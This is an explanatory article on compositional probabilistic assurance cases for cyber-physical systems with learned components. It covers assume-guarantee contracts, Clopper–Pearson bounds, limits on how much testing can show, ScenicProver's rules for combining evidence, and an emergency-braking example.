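# Compositional probabilistic assurance cases for cyber-physical systems with learned components

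## Assurance cases, contracts and the limits of testing the whole system

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world, as in a car with automatic emergency braking, a drone or an airliner under autopilot. Many of these systems now contain learned components, which are trained from data. They are typically neural networks that turn camera images or other sensor readings into information the rest of the software can use, such as the distance to the car in front. An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim in a stated setting.

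To build a compositional probabilistic assurance case, engineers divide the system into components, gather evidence about each by testing or proof, and combine the results into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system is safe, with a stated level of confidence in that bound. The obvious alternative is to run the complete system many times and count the failures. Comparing the two approaches requires some statistics and a precise way to state what each component must do.

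### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power wrote assurance cases, usually called "safety cases", long before their products included neural networks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a car never comes within two metres of the car ahead. Evidence establishes the facts, and can be a test log, a proof or a manufacturer's data sheet. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In the classical form, engineers split a claim about a system, such as an aircraft's control system, into subclaims about its components and operating conditions, then support each subclaim with design checks, test results and formal proofs.

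That approach relied on precise specifications, which learned components lack. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines which images show a braking lorry, so a prover has no statement to prove. A good benchmark score does not replace a specification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movement over time, which a model's accuracy does not measure. A network that labels 99% of images correctly might do no harm if its mistakes are scattered across isolated frames, but it might also make them in consecutive frames while the car approaches an obstacle.

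Regulators of automated driving have nevertheless begun to ask for safety cases. California rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which take effect in stages, require manufacturers to prepare a "structured safety case", according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety-case approach.

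Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month after adoption, while an official of the responsible working party, quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027. Countries that take part only through a 1998 agreement, including the United States, must also write the rules into national law, a process that NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes. Under the rules, manufacturers must show "no unreasonable risk", and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This standard is stated in words, and a probabilistic case is one way to quantify it.

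### Contracts

A component-by-component argument needs an exact statement of what each component does and when. A contract states this as an assumption and a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. The running example in *ScenicProver*, a tool for building assurance cases (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), is an emergency braking system with a distance estimator, a controller and an actuator. In a smaller version with invented numbers, a car travels at no more than 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards a stationary car that is initially more than 20 metres away, and the system takes a reading every tenth of a second.

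| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | No rain or snow in the air | The reading is within 0.5 m of the true distance |
| Brake controller | None | If the reading is 20.5 m or less, the command is to brake fully |
| Actuator | Dry road | On a command to brake fully, the car slows by at least 6 m/s every second |

If the true distance is 20 metres or less, the reading is 20.5 metres or less, so the controller commands full braking. The car may have covered up to 1.4 metres since the previous reading, which leaves at least 18.6 metres. Stopping from 14 metres per second at that deceleration takes at most 14²/(2 × 6), or 16.3 metres, so the car stops with more than two metres to spare. The three contracts together therefore imply a contract for the whole car: in dry, clear conditions, with the speed and starting distance as described, it never comes within two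 metres of the car ahead. The controller's threshold has to allow for the sensor's error. If the engineers had set it at 20 metres, every component could have met its contract while the car braked later than the argument requires.

A contract holds or fails on a trace, which records the state of the system and its surroundings at each time step of one run. A trace satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. In a snowstorm, for example, the distance sensor satisfies its contract whatever it reports, because the contract covers only clear air. A contract can therefore hold in 99.9% of runs merely because its assumption seldom holds. The contract for the whole car doesn't cover snow either, so the assurance case needs other evidence about snow.

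A contract can be false even when it is clearly written, as Zheng and colleagues stress for learned components in particular, so each contract needs its own support. The kind of support can vary. The controller is a few lines of ordinary code that do not depend on the weather, so engineers can prove its contract. They can measure braking on a test track. If the distance comes from a camera and a neural network, they cannot prove the contract and must test it. Vin and colleagues allow all three kinds of support in one assurance case, and their tool also lets users assume a contract at a stated probability, for example based on a manufacturer's specification.

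### What the two numbers mean

Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a car to keep its distance in at least a given percentage of cases, with a given confidence. The percentage and the confidence are easy to confuse.

The value p is the percentage of the system's runs in which the claim holds, when those runs are drawn from a stated distribution of roads, weather and traffic. Changing the distribution can change p even if the car stays the same. The value also depends on what counts as a run, since one failure per thousand miles is far more frequent than one per thousand ten-hour flights.

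The confidence, c, describes the method that produced the lower bound p. A tester must estimate the true probability of safety from a sample of runs, and a lucky sample makes a system look safer than it is. If a method with 99.9% confidence were used on many samples, at least 99.9% of its bounds would lie at or below the true probability. Any single bound is either right or wrong, so "safe with probability at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence" does not mean that this car has a 99.9% chance of being safe enough.

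For counted passes and failures, the standard method is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose a tester carries out n independent runs and k of them pass. The natural estimate k/n is too generous to serve as a lower bound, since the true value is often below it. Clopper and Pearson instead look for the value of p that is so low that a result this good, k passes or more, would occur with probability only 1 − c. That value is the solution of

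$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i} = 1-c .$$

Anything lower would make the observed result an even greater fluke. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are few. With 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence it gives these values:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Observed pass rate | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
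|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.31% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.08% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 97.60% |

The bound requires the runs to be independent draws from the same distribution, so a thousand near-copies of one junction on one sunny afternoon do not count as a thousand runs. The tester must also fix the number of runs, n, beforehand. Someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good has many chances to get a good result by luck, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in advance for this reason.

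### How many runs without a failure

The best result a tester can hope for is no failures at all, and in that case the equation collapses to something anyone can work out by hand. If the system fails with probability e per run, it survives n independent runs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of e or more at confidence c, the tester needs this to be no larger than 1 − c. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e when e is small, gives

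$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-c)\big)}{e} .$$

Showing with 99.9% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 6,900 runs without a failure, which is ln(1000), or about 6.9, divided by the failure rate of 0.001. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 9,230. Showing that the system fails less than once in a billion runs takes about 6.9 billion runs without a failure.

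Increasing confidence from 95% to 99.9% raises the numerator from 3.0 to 6.9 and so requires a little over twice as many runs, while each tenfold reduction in the failure probability to be demonstrated requires ten times as many.

This problem first arose in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the traditional requirement that life-critical systems have a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than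 ten copies. One failure is also very weak evidence. By the formula above, 99.9% confidence requires 6.9 billion missions without a failure, or nearly eight million years of operation.

Butler and Finelli considered ways around the limits of testing. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that steep trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Another was to test faster than real time. This works in theory for a system that takes one input a day, but a flight controller takes ten or more a second.

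Simulation has changed that last calculation somewhat. If one simulated run takes a minute, 6.9 billion of them would occupy 10,000 computers for about sixteen months, which is expensive but feasible. However, Vin and colleagues say that their test-based bounds are sound for the simulated system, and at one failure in a billion runs, even a tiny difference between simulator and road matters. If the simulator omits a hazard that causes one failure in a million real runs, the failure rate from that hazard alone is a thousand times the rate being tested.

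Cars have the same problem as aircraft, though they need less testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as a run and uses the fatality rate of American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the standard. By the formula, showing with 95% confidence that cars meet this standard takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. This is the optimistic case because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of American drivers.

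The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, regretted that the report cites neither Butler and Finelli nor similar work by Littlewood and Strigini, both more than two decades older. In the same exchange Phil Koopman, another specialist, called the report dated because later work has examined the limits of such calculations in more detail. Neither criticism affects the arithmetic. If anything, it is too optimistic, because it assumes that the car stays the same throughout testing, and no manufacturer will leave its software unchanged for twelve years.

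A practical amount of test driving cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Under California's new rules, the DMV requires 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, in addition to a safety case. At 95% confidence, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 6,000 per 100 million miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to the figures in Kalra and Paddock. The test miles may well expose a bad system, but the rest of the safety case has to show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

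### Adding up the failures of components

In the braking example, suppose engineers have proved the controller's contract, the sensor's contract holds in 99% of runs, and the actuator's contract holds in 98%. How often do the sensor's and actuator's contracts both hold?

Suppose that in 10,000 runs the sensor breaks its contract in 100 and the actuator breaks its contract in 200. In the worst case, no run has both failures, so 300 runs are bad and 97% are good. If every sensor failure falls in a run where the actuator also fails, only 200 runs are bad and 98% are good. If the failures are independent, about two runs have both, so about 298 are bad and 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.02%, are good.

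An assurance case can use the worst-case bound when the relationship between failures is unknown. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. So if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The 97% lower bound is therefore valid even if heavy rain blinds the sensor and lengthens the braking distance in the same run.

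Assuming independence here would improve the bound by only 0.02 percentage points, and the assumption is hard to check. Independence matters much more when either of two redundant channels is enough to keep the system safe, because it allows engineers to multiply two small failure probabilities into a much smaller one.

If the component figures are bounds from tests, the 97% depends on both being right. Two bounds at 99.9% confidence are both right with a confidence of at least 99.8%, again by the union bound. The 97% also measures how often the contracts hold, which can differ from how often the car is safe. A car whose brakes are slightly weaker than promised will usually stop in time anyway, so the true probability of safety can be well above 98%. Some of the difference between a compositional bound and the truth therefore comes from contracts that are stricter than safety requires.

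### Two strategies

In whole-system, or monolithic, testing, engineers run the complete system, count failures and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound once. They need no contracts or knowledge of the system's internal structure. The tests also capture the closed loop, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, and any interactions between components that nobody thought to write down. However, engineers can't use what they already know, such as a proof about the controller or a guarantee from the sensor's manufacturer, to reduce the number of runs. They must also start the count again after any change to the system, such as retraining the camera's network.

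Composition uses that knowledge, together with operations on contracts, to turn component results into a system result. A proved contract adds nothing to the sum of failure probabilities. Testing a single component can cost much less than running a whole car, and when one component changes, the evidence about the others can remain valid as long as their contracts and operating conditions stay the same.

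Dividing a system into parts is no advantage in itself and can easily make the bound worse. If the target is at most one failure in a thousand runs at 99.9% confidence, whole-system testing needs about 6,900 clean runs. If engineers instead test three components and allow each a third of the permitted failures, every component needs about 20,700 clean runs. That makes 62,000 in all if the tests are separate, and the combined confidence is slightly lower. If one set of complete runs can check all three contracts at once, 20,700 runs are enough, but that is still three times as many as whole-system testing needs. Composition is better only when proofs or trustworthy specifications supply part of the evidence, or when component tests take so little effort that their number hardly matters. The final figure is also conditional on the truth of every specification taken on trust.

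Butler and Finelli's arithmetic still applies in a compositional argument. If the argument depends on a neural network failing less than once in a billion runs, and tests are the only evidence about that network, engineers need 6.9 billion runs without a failure, whether they test the network in a car or on a bench.

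## Rules for combining tests, proofs and assumptions

The union bound covers the case where two contracts must both hold. An assurance case also needs rules for replacing a strong contract with a weaker one, and for combining evidence about different weather or roads. Vin and colleagues give such rules in their ScenicProver paper (November 2025, revised 2026) and prove that each one produces a valid bound from valid bounds.

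### What the probabilities describe

ScenicProver builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A user writes a program that sets features such as the cars' positions and the weather, and each execution draws one scene. At each time step, the system's components compute their outputs from their sensor readings, and the simulator returns the next state of the surroundings, which may include random behaviour by other drivers. These steps repeat until the simulation ends, producing a trace. The components are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the scene and the simulator. The scene program, the simulator and the system together determine a probability distribution over traces, written $\mathcal{T}$, and every probability in the theory refers to it.

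Users write contracts in a logic for finite traces that has operators such as "always" and "next". The braking controller's contract is roughly "always, if the next distance reading is at or below the threshold, the next throttle command is to brake fully". Software can check whether a recorded trace satisfies a formula like this.

A run that violates a contract's assumption counts as satisfying the contract. So if a contract holds with probability at least $p$ and its assumption holds in a fraction $q$ of runs, its guarantee holds in at least $1-(1-p)/q$ of the runs that satisfy the assumption. When $p$ is 99%, this lower bound is 90% if the assumption holds in a tenth of runs, and zero if it holds in a hundredth. ScenicProver's assurance cases list how many tested runs violated the assumption, so readers can spot a contract that seldom applied.

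### Tests, proofs and assumptions as sources of a bound

Vin and colleagues use the term "verification procedure" for anything that produces a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds. The procedure $\mathcal{V}$ takes the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ and a confidence $c$, and returns a number. It is sound for a contract $C$ if

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{T},c) \le \Pr(\mathcal{T}\models C)\big) \ge c ,$$

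where $\mathcal{T}\models C$ means that a trace drawn from $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies $C$. This is the earlier definition of confidence written as a formula. Soundness rules out overstatement and nothing else. A procedure that always returns 0 is sound for every contract.

To test a contract, ScenicProver draws $n$ scenes, simulates each one, evaluates the contract on the resulting traces and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to compute a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds from the number of passes. The procedure stays sound if it undercounts passes, since that only lowers the bound, but it must never overcount them. Because a trace records what every component did, a single simulation can provide evidence about all the contracts in the system.

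The user writes the proof, and Lean 4, a proof assistant, checks each step. The procedure returns 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. A 0 means only that the attempt produced no evidence, and the contract may well be true. A valid proof covers every possible trace, including those that $\mathcal{T}$ never produces, so the result does not depend on the distribution or the confidence, and the engineer can enter it at 100% confidence.

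ScenicProver translates the component and its contract into Lean, using the LeanLTL library for the temporal operators. Scenic programs may contain any Python code, which is very hard to formalise in full, so Vin and colleagues translated only a subset: arithmetic, minimum and maximum, rounding up and down, and a few similar functions. That is enough for a braking rule, or for a median filter that picks the middle of three sensor readings. Even the simple braking example involves multiplying variables, and no algorithm can settle every statement of that kind, so a person has to supply the proof and the software only checks it. The result also depends on a faithful translation, since the car runs the original component rather than the translated one that Lean checks.

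When a user assumes that a contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, the theory treats those values as though a sound procedure had returned them. Engineers can therefore write the whole argument before they have the evidence, and the printed assurance case marks these entries as assumed. If an assumed value is too high, every figure derived from it is no longer justified.

### Refinement

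Refinement lets evidence for a stronger contract also support a weaker one. A contract $C_1$ with assumption $A_1$ refines a contract $C_2$ with assumption $A_2$ if, on every trace, $A_2$ implies $A_1$ and satisfying $C_1$ implies satisfying $C_2$. A bound $p$ for $C_1$ at confidence $c$ then also holds for $C_2$ at the same confidence.

Suppose tests show that a distance sensor's readings are within 0.5 metres in clear air with probability at least 99.2%. The weaker contract "within 1 metre in clear air, in daylight" then also holds with probability at least 99.2%, because every trace that satisfies the original contract satisfies this one too. The true probability for the weaker contract may be higher, since runs with an error of 0.6 metres, for example, now pass. The rule does not give this higher figure, so an engineer who wants it has to test the weaker contract directly.

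Refinement steps are usually where the physics of the system is used. The components' contracts cover readings, commands and deceleration, while the system's contract covers the distance to the car ahead. Deriving the system's contract from the components' contracts requires calculating stopping distances, as in the small braking example. A separate tool called Pacti automates many contract operations, but it works on the contracts as formulas and cannot check whether a real system satisfies them. When Pacti cannot settle a refinement, the ScenicProver user writes a Lean proof.

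### Requiring both contracts to hold

Three operations combine two contracts that must both hold. Composition joins contracts on two connected components into one contract on the component they form. Conjunction and strong merge each join two contracts on the same component. The formulas below leave out clauses that make a guarantee true whenever its assumption fails, because those clauses do not change which traces satisfy the contract.

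| Operation | Assumption of the result | Guarantee of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | (A₁ and A₂), or (A₁ and not G₁), or (A₂ and not G₂) | (A₁ implies G₁) and (A₂ implies G₂) |
| Conjunction | A₁ or A₂ | (A₁ implies G₁) and (A₂ implies G₂) |
| Strong merge | A₁ and A₂ | G₁ and G₂ |

The composed contract assumes that if both components meet their contracts, then both components' assumptions hold. The environment therefore has to satisfy only the assumptions that the components do not satisfy for each other. For example, if a controller assumes an accurate distance reading and the sensor guarantees one, the composed contract does not need to assume it.

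All three operations have the same probability rule. If the contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, at confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, the result holds with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1 \quad\text{at confidence}\quad c_1 c_2 .$$

This again uses the union bound. If a distance estimator's contract holds in at least 99.5% of runs and an actuator's in at least 99%, both at 99.9% confidence, the composed contract holds in at least 98.5% of runs, at 99.8% confidence. Adding a controller with a proved contract leaves the bound at 98.5%. In general, the bound is 1 minus the sum of all the failure probabilities, so it can fall to zero when there are many contracts, as it does with twenty contracts at 95% each.

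Conjunction and strong merge cover different runs. Suppose one contract on a camera system guarantees readings within 0.5 metres in daylight, and another guarantees no missing readings in dry weather. Their conjunction applies in daylight or in dry weather, so a missing reading on a dry night violates it. Their strong merge guarantees both properties but applies only on dry days, so the same missing reading doesn't violate it. Every run that satisfies the conjunction also satisfies the strong merge, and Vin and colleagues use this fact to extend the probability rule from conjunction to strong merge. An engineer who chooses strong merge gets a simpler contract but loses the guarantees for dry nights and wet days.

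### Weak merge

Of the operations in ScenicProver, only weak merge is new. It joins contracts that cover different conditions, and in each run relies on just one of them. The merged contract assumes "$A_1$ or $A_2$" and guarantees "$G_1$ or $G_2$". The engineer needs a bound $p_1$ for $C_1$ over the runs where $A_1$ holds, and a bound $p_2$ for $C_2$ over all the other runs. If $A_1$ holds in a fraction $q$ of runs, the merged contract holds with probability at least

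$$p_1 q + p_2 (1-q) \quad\text{at confidence}\quad c_1 c_2 .$$

Suppose 60% of runs take place in daylight, where a distance contract holds with probability at least 99.9%, and in the remaining runs a night-time contract holds with probability at least 98%. The merged bound is 0.6 × 99.9% + 0.4 × 98%, or 99.14%.

The union bound also gives 99.14% when failure rates are measured over all runs. Each contract holds automatically outside its own conditions, so the daylight contract fails in at most 0.06% of all runs and the night-time contract in at most 0.8%. Adding the failure rates within each contract's own conditions, 0.1% and 2%, would give only 97.9%. When two contracts divide the conditions between them without overlap, the formula for weak merge therefore gives no better bound than the union bound. It does let engineers gather evidence for each set of conditions separately, and gather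 no more for conditions that a proof already covers.

ScenicProver implements this for the case where one contract has a proof, in a form that does not require the user to know $q$:

1. Draw $n$ scenes and check that Lean accepts the proof of $C_1$.
2. Count every scene in which $A_1$ holds as a pass, without simulating it.
3. Simulate the remaining scenes and count those that satisfy $C_2$.
4. Put the total number of passes out of $n$ into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

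If the tester has computer time for about 1,000 simulations and the proof covers 60% of scenes, the tester can draw about 2,500 scenes. With no failures, the lower bound on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 99.72%, compared with 99.31% for 1,000 scenes that all need simulation. The upper bound on the failure probability is about 60% smaller, the same as the share of scenes that the proof covers.

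The saving depends on being able to tell from the starting scene whether $A_1$ will hold. This is easy for weather that stays fixed during a run, but impossible for a condition such as "no other car cuts in". But conditions that appear in both assumptions need no advance check. If such a condition holds, the proof covers the run. If it fails, both assumptions fail and the run counts as a pass.

The "or" in the guarantee makes the merged contract less precise when the original guarantees differ. If one contract guarantees readings within 0.5 metres by day and the other within 2 metres at night, the merged contract guarantees only 2 metres at all times, because either guarantee may be the one that holds. Weak merge is therefore most useful when both contracts make the same guarantee, such as when a manufacturer guarantees a sensor's accuracy in good weather and engineers test for the same accuracy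 in bad weather.

### Independent evidence and independent failures

The confidence $c_1c_2$ rests on the explicit assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that a lucky sample in one test does not make a lucky sample in another more likely. A ScenicProver user can easily break this assumption by using the same simulated runs to test several contracts. If those runs happen to contain unusually easy roads, the test results for all the contracts will be too favorable.

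Anyone who doubts that the evidence for different bounds is independent can use the union bound, which gives a combined confidence only slightly lower than independence would. For two bounds at 99.9% confidence, the union bound gives 0.998, compared with 0.999², or 0.998001, under independence. For twenty bounds, the figures are 0.98 and 0.9802. Neither method accounts for an error that affects every test in the same way, such as unrealistic rain in a simulator. Such an error makes each bound unreliable as evidence about a real car, however many runs support it.

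The theory does not assume that failures are independent, because the union bound holds without that assumption. Even with many contracts, the resulting bound is only slightly lower than it would be under independence. If each of twenty contracts holds with probability 99.5%, adding the failure probabilities gives a lower bound of 90% on the probability that all twenty hold. Multiplying the success probabilities, as independence would permit, gives 90.5%.

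### Other theories of probabilistic contracts

Researchers combined contracts with probability well before ScenicProver, mostly for models with known probabilities. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) defines contracts in which some input variables follow a probability distribution and others may take any value. Engineers can use these contracts to analyse a system's reliability one module at a time.

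Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and colleagues at Oxford developed rules for probabilistic automata. An automaton of this kind is a diagram of states in which each step consists of a free choice among the available actions, followed by a random move to a new state with known probabilities. The free choices stand for whatever the designers cannot predict, and a claim about the system has to be true however they turn out. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, write such claims as triples of the form

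$$\langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A}\; M\; \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G} .$$

Whenever a system contains component $M$ and satisfies assumption $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, the guarantee $G$ holds with probability at least $p_G$. So if another component ensures $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, the two together ensure $G$ with probability at least $p_G$.

In one example, a controller must shut down a device and should warn it first, which it does with probability 0.8. The device fails during shutdown with probability 0.1 if it receives no warning, and never fails if it does. To check the triple for the device, the software searches for a pattern of free choices that respects the assumption but breaks the guarantee. Any pattern that respects the assumption omits the warning at most 20% of the time, so the device fails at most 2% of the time. An assumption that holds with probability 0.8 therefore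 supports a guarantee that the device shuts down without failing with probability at least 0.98.

The rule $p_1+p_2-1$ gives a much weaker bound here. The contract "the warning comes first" holds with probability 0.8 and the contract "a warned device does not fail" holds with probability 1, so the combined bound is 0.8. This rule counts every broken contract as a system failure, although in the device model a device that receives no warning fails only 10% of the time. Weak merge recovers the full result, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, but only if the engineer adds evidence about the device when it receives no warning.

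The Oxford rules depend heavily on having that model. When two automata run together, the probabilities of their random moves multiply, so the model treats those moves as independent. A common cause such as rain affects both components only if the modeller has included it. The rules are also incomplete, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, because a claim can be true of a system even when no suitable assumption exists to prove it. Their software tries to learn an assumption and returns lower and upper bounds when it cannot find one.

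When verification involves analysing a model rather than running tests, composition helps by making the model smaller. The lecture slides of the SFM-11:CONNECT Summer School, *Compositional probabilistic verification* (2011), include an algorithm by which three processes reach agreement. The full model had about two billion states and exhausted the computer's memory, while the compositional method finished in under eight minutes. But on several versions of a network configuration protocol with a time limit, the compositional method took roughly two to three times as long as analysing the whole model.

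Exact probabilities are rarely available for a learned component. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the Oxford rules to probabilities given by formulas with unknown parameters. The extended rules yield a set of parameter values for which the system is certain to meet its target. Neither ScenicProver nor the original Oxford rules can produce such a set. The set may leave out some values for which the system also meets its target. In one example, the compositional rule proves a claim for every value of a parameter up to 0.1, while analysis of the whole model proves it up to 1/9.

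The longer version, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026), also covers probabilities that are known only to lie within some range and may change from step to step. Most of its results for such probabilities are negative. Suppose an analyst knows that a detector's error rate is between 1% and 5%, and works out the worst case by assuming that the rate stays the same each time the detector is in a given state. Once the detector is connected to a vehicle, its error rate in that state may be 1% when the vehicle is cruising and 5% when it is braking. The analyst's worst case did not include this variation, so the usual rule can produce a false guarantee. Mertens and colleagues show that the rule becomes valid again if the analysis of each component lets the probabilities vary with the history of the run, provided that the range of possible distributions has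 no gaps and the method of connecting components preserves this property.

Another approach puts the probability inside the contract. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, give the example of a building whose temperature must be comfortable with a probability above 80% at any time of day. A system either meets such a contract or does not, and the probability refers to one moment at a time, whereas ScenicProver's probabilities refer to whole runs. If a car is safe at each of 1,000 time steps with probability 99.9%, every run could still contain an unsafe step, because the union bound on the probability of failure is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%. Safety claims usually need the probability over a whole run, but requirements about comfort or average service are easier to state moment by moment.

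Li and colleagues can also compute a controller that satisfies the contract, which ScenicProver does not attempt. They turn this into a numerical optimisation problem and apply the method to electrical power distribution in aircraft, among other examples. The method works for linear systems with random disturbances of known kinds, so it does not cover cameras or neural networks.

Hampus and Nyberg work with probabilities of whole traces, as ScenicProver does, and their contracts can require, for example, that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours be below 0.05. According to Mertens and colleagues, Hampus and Nyberg's 2024 theory includes a formal deduction system for proving probabilistic properties. Vin and colleagues consider it close to their own work but concerned mainly with abstract theory. ScenicProver adds a way to obtain the probabilities. It attaches a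 confidence to each bound, so a finite number of runs of a black box can count as evidence without anyone knowing the box's failure probability in advance.

### What composition costs when every component needs tests

In the earlier example, testing three components separately took far more runs than testing the whole system. The disadvantage grows quickly with the number of components. Suppose the target is a system failure probability of at most $e$, and $k$ components each receive an equal share, $e/k$. The number of failure-free runs for each component is then

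$$n \approx \frac{k}{e}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-c} .$$

To claim that a system of 20 components succeeds in 99.9% of runs, each component may fail in at most one run in 20,000. Showing this at 99.9% confidence takes about 138,000 failure-free runs per component, compared with 6,900 for testing the whole system. Testing all 20 components separately takes about 2.8 million runs and gives a combined confidence of only 98%. For a combined confidence of 99.9%, each component must be tested at 99.995% confidence, which takes about 198,000 runs each.

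A tester who is simulating the complete system anyway can avoid this by counting a run as a pass only if all 20 contracts hold in it, then applying the Clopper–Pearson formula once, to the number of passes. About 6,900 runs without a failure are enough. The example with three components needed 20,700 complete runs because it bounded each contract separately. But this method is whole-system testing with a stricter definition of a pass, and the division into components adds only a record of which contract failed.

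Proof reduces the number of components that share the allowance. If engineers prove 18 of the 20 contracts, the other two components need about 13,800 runs each. If they prove 19, the last component needs 6,900, the same as whole-system testing. To need fewer than 6,900, they must have a proof or a trusted guarantee that covers some of the last component's conditions. With 60% of scenes covered, weak merge reduces the 6,900 simulations to about 2,760. Vin and colleagues gained their advantage in both the braking and drone examples by skipping scenes this way.

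A trusted guarantee works like a proof if the user enters it at 100%. At any lower figure, it uses up some of the failures that the overall claim permits. A specification accepted at 99.95% uses half of the failures permitted by a 99.9% claim, so every remaining test has to be twice as long. If a specification is accepted at 99%, no amount of testing on everything else can establish the 99.9% claim.

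Composition can also be worthwhile when component tests use far fewer resources than whole-system runs. If $k$ components all need separate tests, the total number of component runs is $k^2$ times the number of whole-system runs. For 20 components, a component test must therefore use less than 1/400 of the resources of a whole-system run, or about 1/570 after the adjustment for confidence. Bench tests of a small piece of software may well meet that condition, but full simulations with rendered camera images will not.

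Engineers can improve on these figures by dividing the allowed failures unequally among the components. The total cost of testing is lowest when each component's share is proportional to the square root of the cost of one of its tests. For two components that cost 1 and 100 units per test, this division reduces the total cost by 40% compared with an equal one.

A compositional case breaks even more easily on updates than on the original assessment. After a change to one of the 20 components, whole-system testing requires 6,900 new complete runs, while a compositional case requires 138,000 new runs of the changed component. The compositional case is therefore cheaper to update if a component run costs less than a twentieth of a complete run. If engineers retrain a network every month, these savings could eventually outweigh the higher cost of the original case.

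The combining rules require all the bounds to refer to the same distribution of traces, a condition that bench tests and reused test results can violate. The distribution depends on the whole system, because the car's actions affect what its components encounter next. If a new camera network detects obstacles slightly later, the car will brake harder, so the old brake tests covered gentler use than the brakes will now get. A bench test has the same weakness if its inputs differ from those in the moving car. ScenicProver currently avoids the problem with bench tests by simulating the components in a complete scene, but this loses most of the saving. A proved contract still applies because it holds on every trace, and a manufacturer's guarantee carries over if its stated conditions still include the new way of driving.

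## Automatic emergency braking: a worked assurance case

The main example in ScenicProver is a simulated car that follows another car on a highway and brakes automatically when it gets too close. The safety claim is that the gap between the two cars always stays above 5 metres. Vin and colleagues built two versions of the argument, each with eight hours of simulation. Without any information about the sensors, the claim held with probability at least 91.55%. Manufacturer guarantees for two of the three distance sensors raised the bound to 94.59%. Both bounds hold with 99.8% confidence.

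Vin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to testing the system as a monolith. Their appendix gives both assurance cases with all the counts, so readers can recalculate the totals and check this explanation.

### Three sensors and a median

Each simulated sensor takes the true distance to the car ahead and adds an error. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance, more often when the car ahead has a small profile. The laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow, because particles in the air can block the beam. The camera adds a small amount of Gaussian noise. ScenicProver can use realistic sensors from the simulators it supports, but this example models the camera with a one-line formula and so contains no trained network.

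A median filter outputs the middle of the three readings. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres and two sensors read 29.95 and 30.08. If the third reads 55, the filter outputs 30.08, and if it reads 12, the filter outputs 29.95. If the third reading falls between the other two, the filter outputs that reading, which is also accurate. So when any two readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the output is too, however wrong the third is.

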